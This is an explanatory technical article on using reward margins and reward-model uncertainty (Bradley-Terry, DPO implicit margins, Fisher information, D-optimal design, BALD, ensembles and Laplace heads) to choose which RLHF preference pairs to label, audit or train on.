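# Reward margins and reward-model uncertainty as guides to the most informative preference data

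## Preference pairs, reward scores and the margin between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for fitting language models to human judgements of quality. Developers collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, and a person or an AI judge picks the better response. They use many such pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Labels cost money and some are wrong, so developers need to choose carefully which pairs to work on. They commonly use two signals from the reward model: the margin, which is the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair, and an estimate of how uncertain the model is about those scores. These signals help them decide which pairs to label, which labels to check again, and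 which pairs to train on or drop.

### From rankings to scores

A labeller reads two responses to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" Response A is "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, eleven for a hard one." Response B is "Eleven minutes." The labeller picks A. The examples below reuse this pair with invented scores and probabilities.

Preference pairs are usually collected in bulk. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked responses, with each ranking covering four to nine responses to one prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each one produced 6 to 36 pairs. Because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, the number of pairs overstates how much independent judgement a dataset contains. When the InstructGPT team shuffled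 all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, and the team switched to processing all pairs from a prompt together.

The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs one number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for instance, starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and adds a layer that turns the model's internal representation of the end of the response into a score. It also trains generative reward models, which write a critique first and derive the score from it.

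To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability of a preference depend on the margin alone:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ the logistic function. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

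loss = −log σ(r(response labelled better) − r(other response))

The margin is thus the log-odds of the preference. The table lists the preference probability for some margins, along with the loss on a single pair (natural logarithm) when the label agrees with the model and when it disagrees.

| Size of the margin | Probability of preferring the higher-scored response | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label contradicts |
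|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.4 and B a score of 1.4. The margin is 1, and the model implies that 73 labellers in 100 would choose A. The other 27 would choose B without making a mistake.

Reading the probability as a share of labellers rests on assumptions that Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each response has a fixed true value, but each annotator perceives it with a personal bias and picks whichever response looks better. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula results; a normal distribution gives the older Thurstone model. Sun and colleagues also note that the formula is usually used to rank competitors,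 which are compared many times. One public chatbot arena compared 130 language models in more than 1.7 million contests, an average of over 26,000 per model. A response in a preference dataset is typically compared only once, with one other response. The reward model has to infer its score from the text, based on people's choices in other pairs, so the margin of 1 for the egg pair is a prediction and could be badly wrong even if the model is good on average.

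The loss is computed from the signed margin, which is the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other. It is +1 for the egg pair as labelled, and would be −1 if the labeller had picked B. A negative margin means the model gave the higher score to the response labelled worse. The absolute margin drops the sign, and it is the only margin available before anyone has labelled the pair.

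A pair's weight in the training update depends on the sign of its margin as well as the size. The weight is 1 − σ(signed margin), which is 0.27 at +1, 0.50 at a tie, 0.73 at −1 and 0.98 at −4. Pairs that the model orders contrary to their labels therefore weigh more than ties, and those with the largest margins weigh the most, whether the model or the label is wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast single-pass models, states that updates are largest where the two scores are similar, but this is true only among pairs that the model already orders as labelled.

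### The zero point and the scale

Adding 10 to both egg scores makes them 12.4 and 11.4, but the margin is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of reward-model ensembles (several reward models used together), points out that the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 2.4 therefore has no meaning alone, and the loss gives no basis for comparing it with the score of a response to another prompt. The InstructGPT team chose a zero point by shifting all scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0.

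This freedom matters when several models score the same response. If each model has a different constant, the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless. *Helping or Herding?* addresses this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Margins can be compared across models without this penalty, because each model's constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

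Doubling every score changes the loss, because the egg margin rises from 1 to 2 and the implied probability from 73% to 88%. The data therefore fix the scale in principle, but in practice a margin of 1 doesn't always mean 73%, partly because annotators differ in reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes a common extension that multiplies the margin by a reliability factor, so that careful annotators follow the score order more closely than careless ones. If a model is fitted without that factor, its scores absorb the effect of reliability, and the same two responses get a larger margin when the labels come from a more consistent group.

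Another part lies with the fitted model, which can order pairs well and still be over- or underconfident. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right for optimising a language model, but selecting data by margin also relies on the margin's size. In *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, models built on the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gave probabilities clustered more closely around 0.5 than models built on the 4-billion version. A fixed rule such as "re-check everything with a margin under 0.5" would therefore select more pairs with the smaller model, even from the same data.

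Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, can be partly corrected. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits a separate temperature T for each scorer on 11,026 held-out pairs and computes the probability as σ(margin/T). With T = 2, the egg margin of 1 would give a probability of 62%. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate responses, instead standardises each scorer's outputs within a prompt by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This suits a long list of candidates, but with two responses and one score for each, it would give every unequal pair a margin of √2, about 1.41, and so remove the information in the margin's size.

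### The margin inside the language model

All the margins so far are explicit margins, which come from a separate reward model. The language model being trained also has its own margin. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* while developing the method of the same name (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

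Their starting point is the usual aim of RLHF, to find the language model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt and y the response. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from a fixed reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood before preference training, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

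π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The divisor Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one and depends on the prompt alone. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it sums over all possible responses, but it is another constant for each prompt, so it cancels in the margin. The remaining term, β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], is the implicit reward, and the difference between two implicit rewards is the implicit margin. DPO uses this margin in the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the explicit one and trains the language model directly.

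Suppose that in the egg pair, A has a log-probability of −24 under the reference model and −20 under the model in training, while B has −7 and −5. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, so the implicit margin is 0.2 in favour of A. B is still far more probable than A, mostly because it is shorter, but the implicit margin measures only how much more training has raised A's log-probability than B's. When training starts from the reference model itself, every implicit margin is zero at first, so the margins cannot rank pairs until some training has taken place.

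A language model that had solved the problem above exactly would have implicit margins equal to the explicit ones. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the remaining gap between the two margins to measure how much a model can learn from a pair. In the egg example, the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

### Two reasons for doubt

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give even odds in both cases. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means that it comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as knowledge grows, so a dictionary would remove it. The coin toss has aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the event itself and remains until the coin lands.

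A margin of zero can arise in two ways. The people whose preferences the model is learning may be evenly split over the eggs, with half preferring the fuller answer and half the quick one. The pair is then a near-tie, and more labels will only confirm the split. Or the training data may have held too few cooking questions for the model to judge the answers well, in which case more labels would help a lot. Because the margin is the same in both cases, *RewardUQ* classes it as a measure of uncertainty about the preference that does not account for uncertainty about the reward.

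Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires a range for each score, which most methods derive from the disagreement within an ensemble. Suppose A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.4, each ±0.1. The margin then lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the probability that people prefer A lies between 0.69 and 0.77. If each score is instead ±1.5, the margin could be anywhere from −2 to 4 and the probability anywhere from 0.12 to 0.98. The point estimate is 0.73 in both cases, but a label on this pair would probably change the model much only when the range is wide.

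Whether doubt counts as chance or ignorance depends on the information the model is given. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature can separate two classes that overlapped without it, so doubt that seemed due to chance was in fact due to ignorance. A split over the eggs might disappear if the prompt mentioned that the cook was in a hurry. More labels on the original prompt would never reveal that the split depended on this detail.

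### Auditing, labelling and training

An audit searches existing labels for mis-ranked pairs, where the recorded label is the reverse of a careful judgement. The natural signal is the signed margin. If someone had clicked the wrong button and recorded B as the better egg answer, the signed margin would be −1. That is weak evidence of a mistake, because 27 labellers in 100 would sincerely choose B. A margin of −4 would be far stronger evidence. The audit also needs a scorer that did not produce the labels. In many DPO datasets, as Huang and colleagues note, a reward model supplied them. That model's signed margin is then positive for every pair by construction.

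An acquisition rule is a formula that ranks unlabelled pairs by how useful their labels are likely to be. Since these pairs have no label to compare with the margin's sign, the rule can use only the absolute margin and the model's uncertainty. It should favour pairs whose labels the model cannot predict but can learn from. The labels may be used to train a reward model or to train a language model directly, and the most useful pairs may differ between the two.

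Choosing which scored pairs to train on is a different task, because the labels and scores already exist and the aim is a better language model. Both explicit and implicit margins are available. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that got good results by keeping pairs with large explicit margins, and other work that did so by keeping pairs with small implicit ones. These rules can conflict, since a pair with large margins of both kinds is a good choice under the explicit rule and a poor one under the implicit rule.

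A signal that is useful for one task can therefore mislead in another. Selecting pairs with the smallest absolute margin for labelling favours near-ties, whose labels are close to coin tosses. An auditor who has such a pair relabelled will often get a different answer, even when the first label was not a mistake. A pair with an explicit margin of 4 and an agreeing label has a weight of only 0.02 in the loss, so further training on it would barely change the reward model that scored it. The same pair may still be very useful for training a language model whose implicit margin on it is near zero. A labelling rule that skips large margins also skips the unlabelled pairs on which the reward model is confidently wrong, and those pairs most need a person's judgement.

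Huang and colleagues describe a pair from a real dataset in which the reward model scored a wrong answer above the correct one by 6.2, and so labelled it as better. The language model's implicit margin was −5.5, favouring the correct answer. A selection score that subtracts the signed implicit margin from the explicit one gives this pair 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, which would put it near the top of the training set. An auditor would have treated the same disagreement as a reason to recheck the label. Huang and colleagues instead take the absolute value of each margin before subtracting, which lowers the score to 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. When they had GPT-4 re-judge the top tenth of pairs under each score, it agreed with the labels more often under the absolute version. However, the absolute version doesn't distinguish pairs whose correct label the language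 model strongly contradicts from pairs it has already learned, and gives both low scores.

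## How much one more label can teach the model

Fisher information is a standard statistical measure of how much an observation can reveal about a model's parameters. A short derivation for a single comparison explains why developers often label pairs with small margins and shows where that practice fails.

### The information in one comparison

The derivation is simplest for a linear reward, in which the score is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y). The last layer of a typical reward model has this form, and the rest of the network supplies the features φ. For responses A and B, let d = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) be the feature difference. The margin is then m = w · d, and a labeller picks A with probability p = σ(m). Let t be 1 if the labeller picks A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is

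t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)

and its gradient with respect to the weights is (t − p)d. Fisher information is the average, over the possible labels, of this gradient's outer product with itself. The labeller picks A with probability p, which contributes (1 − p)², and B with probability 1 − p, which contributes p². So

I = [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] d dᵀ = p(1 − p) d dᵀ

where d dᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢdⱼ. The label t has dropped out, so a developer can estimate the information in a pair before paying anyone to judge it. Information from independent comparisons adds up, and with many labels the inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights.

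The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.197 at 1, 0.105 at 2 and 0.018 at 4. If two pairs have equally large feature differences, a label on a pair with a margin of 0 therefore carries about 14 times as much information as a label on a pair with a margin of 4. This is the argument for labeling pairs with small margins. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares an obvious pair to a chess game between a world champion and a newcomer, which reveals little about either player.

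The formula takes p from the model that the labels are meant to improve. At a margin of 4, a label that contradicts the model would change it a great deal, but the model gives such a label a probability of only 1.8%, so the average information is small. If the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, contradicting labels are common, and the formula badly understates how much a label on that pair would teach the model.

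### Pairs that barely differ

Suppose the two egg answers were "Eleven minutes." and "Eleven minutes". Their margin is close to zero, so p(1 − p) is near its maximum. But a label on this pair adds almost no information, because information grows with the square of the feature difference d, which is also close to zero. Selecting pairs by margin alone does not distinguish this pair from one whose responses differ greatly but have nearly equal rewards.

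With a single feature the trade-off has an exact answer. The margin is now m = wd, so d = m/w, and the information is

d² p(1 − p) = m² p(1 − p) / w²

For a given w, this depends only on m² p(1 − p). The logarithm of that product has derivative 2/m − tanh(m/2), so the product peaks where m tanh(m/2) = 2, which gives m ≈ 2.4 and p ≈ 0.92.

| Margin m | p | p(1 − p) | m² p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
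| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.089 |

In this case, the best pair to label is one on which 92 labellers in 100 agree, and even a pair with a margin of 4 is more informative than one with a margin of 1. The information changes little between margins of 2 and 3, so a rough estimate of the margin is enough to find a pair near the peak. But choosing a pair by this rule requires knowing w, which is what the labels are collected to estimate.

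The information in a label also depends on who gives it. If an annotator's reliability factor is β, the probability becomes σ(βm) and the information becomes β² p(1 − p) d dᵀ. At a margin of 0, an annotator with β = 2 provides four times as much information as one with β = 1. At a margin of 2, the more reliable annotator provides less because their answer is too predictable, with β² p(1 − p) equal to 0.071 instead of 0.105. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe methods that choose the pair and the annotator together.

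With more than one feature, large differences can cancel. Suppose a reward model uses only completeness and brevity, each with a weight of 1. In one pair, the first answer is 2 points more complete and 2 points less brief than the second. In another pair, the differences also run in opposite directions but are only 0.1 each. Both margins are zero, but the total information, p(1 − p) times the squared length of d, is 2 for the first pair and 0.005 for the second. A pair in which one answer leads by 2 points on both features has a margin of 4 and total information of 0.14. Among pairs with small margins, the most informative are therefore those whose answers differ greatly in their features but receive about the same reward.

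### Covering the feature space

A thousand labels on the pair with the large gaps would measure very precisely how people trade completeness against brevity, but not how much they care when one answer is better on both. The total information does not show this gap, but the determinant of the information matrix does, because it is zero whenever some combination of weights remains unmeasured.

D-optimal design selects the set of comparisons whose information matrix has the largest determinant. The volume of the confidence region around the estimated weights is proportional to one over the determinant's square root, so a larger determinant means a smaller region. In the example, the developer might add a second pair in which one answer leads equally on both features. The determinant for the two pairs is then m² p(1 − p), where m is the second pair's margin: 0.197 for a margin of 1, 0.439 for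 2.4 and 0.283 for 4. The first pair is an exact tie, and the best second pair to add to it has a moderate margin.

Shen and colleagues use this reasoning to propose combining moderate reward differences with coverage of the feature space. They score a batch of pairs by the determinant of the sum of the matrices p(1 − p) d dᵀ, with p taken from the current model. A "past-aware" version adds the information from earlier labels to the sum, so that a new batch covers what those labels missed. They prefer the determinant to two classical alternatives. A-optimal design minimises the average variance of the weights but requires inverting the matrix, and G-optimal design minimises the variance of predictions but requires the developer to specify which predictions matter.

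Searching every possible batch is infeasible, so Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They start with all candidate pairs included, calculate how quickly the determinant changes with each pair's weight, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. Two identical pairs get identical scores, so the shortcut is less effective at avoiding duplicates than the determinant itself.

In a two-dimensional demonstration, Shen and colleagues trained a small network on simulated preferences and plotted the pairs each rule chose. The D-optimal rule chose varied points and often compared several of them with the same anchor. Choosing the pairs with probabilities closest to 0.5 produced comparisons along lines of equal reward, much as random choice did. Choosing the largest absolute margins compared extreme points with many others. The D-optimal rules also outperformed the others in their experiments on responses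 from language models.

A deep reward model is not linear in its weights, so applying the method requires an approximation. Shen and colleagues treat the outputs of the second-to-last layer as fixed features, choose a batch, and then retrain the whole network, which changes those features. They conjecture that this works because language-model embeddings are already close to linear in the reward. Liu and colleagues, however, note that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models.

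### Doubt and disagreement

Fisher information uses a single estimate of p. Bayesian methods keep a whole range of plausible parameter settings and ask how much a label would narrow it. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, measure the width of that range by its entropy. For an outcome with two possibilities, entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

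which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. Working out directly how far each label would reduce the entropy of the parameters would mean updating the model for every candidate pair and every possible answer. Houlsby and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that the expected reduction equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which depends only on predictions:

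information = h(average of p) − average of h(p)

Both averages are over the plausible parameter settings, which an ensemble of reward models can approximate. The first term is the predictive entropy, or total uncertainty about the label. The second is the expected entropy, the uncertainty that would remain if the parameters were known. Houlsby and colleagues call the criterion Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD).

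| Probabilities from the ensemble | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Half 0.5, half 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| All 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two rows both have an average margin of zero, so a rule that picks the smallest absolute margin treats them alike. Under BALD, the first pair has no value because every member of the ensemble predicts an even split, while a label on the second pair would be strong evidence against half the members. The third pair's average predicted probability is further from 0.5 than the first pair's, but BALD still values it more.

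Houlsby and colleagues show that the criterion also applies to preference pairs, since a comparison is a classification of the difference between two scores. They then tested it on an artificial classification dataset with a block of noisy points on the decision boundary. A rule that maximises predictive entropy did poorly there because it cannot distinguish label noise from model uncertainty. A committee of models that cast simple votes did poorly for the same reason, since a vote discards how uncertain each model is. On many real datasets the entropy rule matched BALD, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. That is little reassurance about using the entropy rule on preference labels, which are noisy at small margins even when nobody makes a mistake.

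BALD and D-optimal design are closely related. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, show how a range of selection methods approximate the same few information measures. If the plausible weights follow a normal distribution, their entropy is a constant minus half the log-determinant of the information matrix, so reducing the entropy means raising the determinant. For one extra comparison, the expected gain then simplifies to

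½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p) s²)

where s is the standard error of the margin given all earlier labels. This expression joins the two signals: the margin enters through p(1 − p), and epistemic uncertainty through s². A tie whose margin the model knows to within 0.2 is worth about 0.007 bits. A pair with a margin of 4 and a standard error of 1.5 is worth 0.028 bits, four times as much, and a pair with a margin of 1 and the same standard error is worth 0.26. A developer who sorts by margin alone would label the tie first.

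The approximation fails when uncertainty is very large. At a margin of 0 and a standard error of 10, the formula gives 2.35 bits, although a label with two possible values can carry at most one bit. Kirsch and Gal warn that the normal approximation can be arbitrarily bad, particularly when there is too little data to concentrate the plausible weights in one place. Houlsby and colleagues saw this problem in practice when BALD sometimes chose badly in the first few rounds, possibly because the model had overfitted. They suggest picking the first points at random.

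Kirsch and Gal also point out that adding up the scores of individual pairs ignores overlap, so the top 500 pairs may be 500 versions of one question. Scoring the batch jointly avoids this, and for BALD a simple procedure that adds one pair at a time reaches at least 63% of the best possible joint score. They add that information about the weights is useful only if those weights affect the prompts that matter. A label on an obscure topic may teach the model a lot about something its users never ask about. An alternative criterion, expected predictive information gain, measures how much a label would reveal about the labels of pairs from the intended use.

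### The argument for near-ties

D-optimal design aims for accurate weights, but Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that a reward model instead needs the correct sign of the margin on every pair. They put a confidence interval around each estimated margin. If the whole interval lies above zero, the order is settled and another label is wasted, even if the interval is wide, whereas an interval that includes zero leaves the order open, even if it is narrow. They object that standard D- and G-optimal designs depend on the width of the intervals but not on their position. The objection applies less fully to Shen and colleagues' version, whose p(1 − p) factor does depend on the margin. However, that factor falls by only a fifth between margins of 0 and 1 and does not take into account whether the sign is settled.

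Near-ties take many labels to resolve. At a reward margin of 0.1, 52.5% of labellers prefer the better response. It takes about 1,600 independent labels on that pair to put the majority two standard errors above 50%, if labels on other pairs provide no information about it. At a margin of 1, it takes about 15. For small margins, the number of labels needed is roughly proportional to one over the margin squared.

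Zhao and Jun build this cost into a measure of how difficult a set of pairs is:

ρ* = the smallest achievable value, over all ways of distributing the labels, of max over pairs of [variance of the estimated margin / (true margin)²]

The variance here is per label collected. In each round, the main algorithm distributes labels to shrink the confidence intervals of the unsettled pairs, drops each pair whose estimated margin exceeds a threshold, and halves the threshold. The final model orders every pair correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, where the developer chooses δ. The number of labels is at most ρ* times logarithmic factors, plus terms for a warm-up phase and for keeping the confidence intervals valid.

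Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method with the same guarantee. The ρ* term matches this bound up to a constant that depends on the largest true margin in the pool. That constant is about 1.2 if the largest margin is 2, about 7 if it is 4 and about 51 if it is 6.

The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The reward is linear in known features of bounded size, and one set of weights generates all the labels through the Bradley-Terry model. The pool of pairs is finite and contains no exact ties. The developer can get a fresh, independent label on the same pair as often as necessary, and knows in advance a lower bound on p(1 − p) across the pool. The confidence intervals hold only for labels collected without looking at earlier answers, so the algorithm ends by collecting all the labels from its main rounds a second time. The constants are also so large that with 4,096 features,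 the number Liu and colleagues list for LLaMA 7B, the warm-up formula alone requires more than 20 billion labels. The theorem is therefore useful for describing how the number of labels grows as the two rewards in a pair get closer, but not for setting a labeling budget.

For practical use, Zhao and Jun offer a greedy rule, which labels the pair with the largest value of

confidence width − |estimated margin|

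where the width is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. The difference is positive only when the interval includes zero. They compare this rule with a G-optimal one on N pairs with entirely separate features, where all but one of the true margins are 1 and the last is a small number ε. The G-optimal rule spreads labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows as N/ε². The greedy rule stops labelling easy pairs once their order is clear, and its total grows as N + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 labels against 200.

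Labelling near-ties helps most when pairs have separate features, as they do here, because only labels on the close pair can settle its order. When pairs share features, labels on other pairs may settle it too. With a single feature, every pair's order depends on the sign of the same weight, so settling one pair's order settles them all. The allocation that minimises ρ* then puts all the labels on the pair with the highest m² p(1 − p), which is the pair with a margin of 2.4 if the pool has one. The greedy rule picks the pair with the largest feature difference until the sign is clear. So even by Zhao and Jun's own criterion, the best pair to label is not always a near-tie whose order is unsettled.

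Zhao and Jun's goal also gives every pair equal importance. As the smallest margin in the pool approaches zero, the number of labels needed grows without limit, and most of them go to ordering responses that people like almost equally. If people are evenly split, there is no correct order to find. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

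### Where a reward model makes its errors

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that larger margins make preferences easier to learn. They start from the fact that a model still orders a pair correctly if the error in its estimated margin is smaller than the true margin. An error of 0.5 cannot reverse a pair with a true margin of 2, but it can reverse one with a true margin of 0.3.

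From this they derive a lower bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model orders correctly. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a true margin of at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity)

where C shrinks as the number of labels grows. Connectivity measures how clearly the compared pairs would reveal a difference between two candidate reward functions, relative to how much those functions differ on the test distribution. For a linear reward it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. It therefore penalises the same gaps as D-optimal design, since a determinant is the product of the eigenvalues and is close to zero when one of them is, unless others are very large.

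To isolate the effect of the margin, Pukdee and colleagues created 16 artificial items with known scores. They then made a second set of scores with the same order but even spacing, which raised the smallest margin to 0.125. Networks trained on comparisons generated from the evenly spaced scores were more accurate, especially on the pairs with the smallest margins, but the difference narrowed as the number of comparisons grew. In another test, they varied how the losing responses were chosen. Drawing them mostly from the very worst or very best items lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

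They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset that a stronger reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
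| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

SHP has the smallest margins but still beats both safety-oriented datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which fits the claim that coverage matters as well as margin. However, four datasets are weak evidence, and UltraFeedback has an advantage because the test prompts resemble its own. PKU-SafeRLHF is also lower than HH-RLHF on both measures, yet no less accurate. The margins in the table are those the models learned, which may differ from people's true margins.

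The results of Zhao and Jun and of Pukdee and colleagues are compatible because they describe the same quantity, the error in a margin relative to its size, under different conditions. Pukdee and colleagues fix the number of labels and find that the errors fall on close pairs. Zhao and Jun require that there be no errors and find that close pairs determine how many labels this takes. Both bounds have the margin squared in the denominator. In the experiment with evenly spaced scores, Pukdee and colleagues changed the preferences to be learned, which a developer choosing pairs to label cannot do. Their finding is therefore no reason to label the pairs with the largest margins.

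Whether to label close or clear pairs depends on the developer's goal. If every pair matters equally and must be ordered correctly, some labels have to go to the near-ties or to pairs that share their features. If the developer wants to order as many pairs correctly as possible with a limited number of labels, near-ties are a poor use of them. When pairs share no features, the 1,600 labels that settle one pair at a margin of 0.1 would settle about 100 pairs at a margin of 1.

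## How reward models estimate their own uncertainty

Estimating how much a reward model would learn from a label requires s, the standard error of the margin. An ordinary reward model outputs only a score for each response, so a developer has to estimate s by finding how far the margin could move while the model still fits its training labels. Most methods produce several versions of the model and measure the spread of their margins. These methods differ mainly in which parts of the model vary between versions. That choice determines how much computation they need and which errors the spread can reveal.

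### Ensembles, from whole models to small heads

The most direct method is to train an ensemble of K complete reward models and use the spread of their margins as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) copied a pretrained language model for each member, replaced the last layer with a randomly initialised one, and fine-tuned the whole network. For each member, they also randomly gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0, so that each one learned from a different half of the data. Plentiful labels pull the members towards the same margins, so the spread is wider where labels are scarce.

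At prediction time, each of the K ensemble members scores both responses. The mean of the K margins is the estimate, and their standard deviation is s. Training and prediction take K times as much compute as for a single model, and storing the ensemble takes K times as much space.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, avoid most of this computation by freezing the language model and training an ensemble of small networks on its output. The frozen model processes each response only once, and its saved features are reused for all later training and prediction. This matters in active learning because the developer retrains the ensemble after every batch of labels. It also makes very large base models usable on a single GPU.

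*RewardUQ* tests a similar design with 20 heads, each a two-layer network with 128 nodes per layer. If the model's features are 4,096 numbers, each head has roughly half a million weights. An optional penalty keeps each head's weights close to their random starting values, so that the heads differ unless the data make their predictions agree. All the heads read the same frozen features, so none can use a distinction that the features leave out.

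Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the features vary too. It freezes the original weights and adds to each chosen weight matrix the product of two thin trainable matrices. At rank 16, the setting in *RewardUQ*, adapting a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. *RewardUQ* trains eight adapters, each with its own linear head. The adapters take up little storage, but each one changes the model's internal layers, so scoring a response takes eight full passes.

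### Getting a range from one model

Monte Carlo dropout trains a single model and varies it at prediction time. Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero, normally only during training. Leaving it on afterwards gives a slightly different score on each run. The version in *RewardUQ* trains a language model with DPO, applies 20 random masks to the features just before the last layer, and computes an implicit reward under each mask. The rest of the network therefore needs to run only once, although the method also needs a pass through the reference model. The spread of the rewards depends on the data and on the dropout rate, which the developer sets (between 1% and 10% in these experiments).

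A Bayesian linear head replaces sampling with a formula. The language model is frozen, and the score is a weighted sum of its features. Before any labels arrive, the weights have a normal distribution around zero with variance 1/λ. Training finds the most probable weights given the labels. The Laplace approximation then treats the remaining uncertainty as another normal distribution, centred on those weights, whose covariance is the inverse of

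H = λI + sum over labelled pairs of p(1 − p) d dᵀ

This is the information matrix from the previous section plus a term for the starting distribution. For a new pair with feature difference d, the standard error of the margin is

s = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d)

The uncertainty estimate is small if earlier comparisons covered the direction d and large if they did not. With 4,096 features, H has 16.8 million entries, which is few compared with the number of parameters in a language model, and each prediction takes one forward pass and one matrix product.

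In active learning, p changes whenever the model does, so the developer would have to recompute the whole sum each round. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out p(1 − p), so each new pair only adds its own d dᵀ. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, this shortcut treats every comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. Apart from the effect of λ, it therefore at least halves the standard error. The formula also takes the frozen features as given, so it leaves out uncertainty about whether they are the right ones.

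### Models that predict noise

Mean-variance models output two numbers per response, a mean score r and a variance v. They treat the score itself as random, so the probability of preferring A becomes the average of

σ(r(A) − r(B) + ε)

where ε is normal noise with variance v(A) + v(B). Larger variances pull the probability towards 0.5. If the egg answers had a mean margin of 2 and a variance of 4 each, the model would predict that about 73% of labellers prefer A, almost the same as for a margin of 1 without noise.

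Labels on that pair alone are consistent with both explanations, so the model can distinguish them only by using what it has learned from other pairs about which kinds of responses people disagree on. The variance is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, so choosing pairs with high predicted variance for labelling would tend to select those on which people will keep disagreeing. *RewardUQ* describes these models but leaves them out of its experiments, on the assumption that the randomness of labels in the Bradley-Terry model already covers all aleatoric uncertainty.

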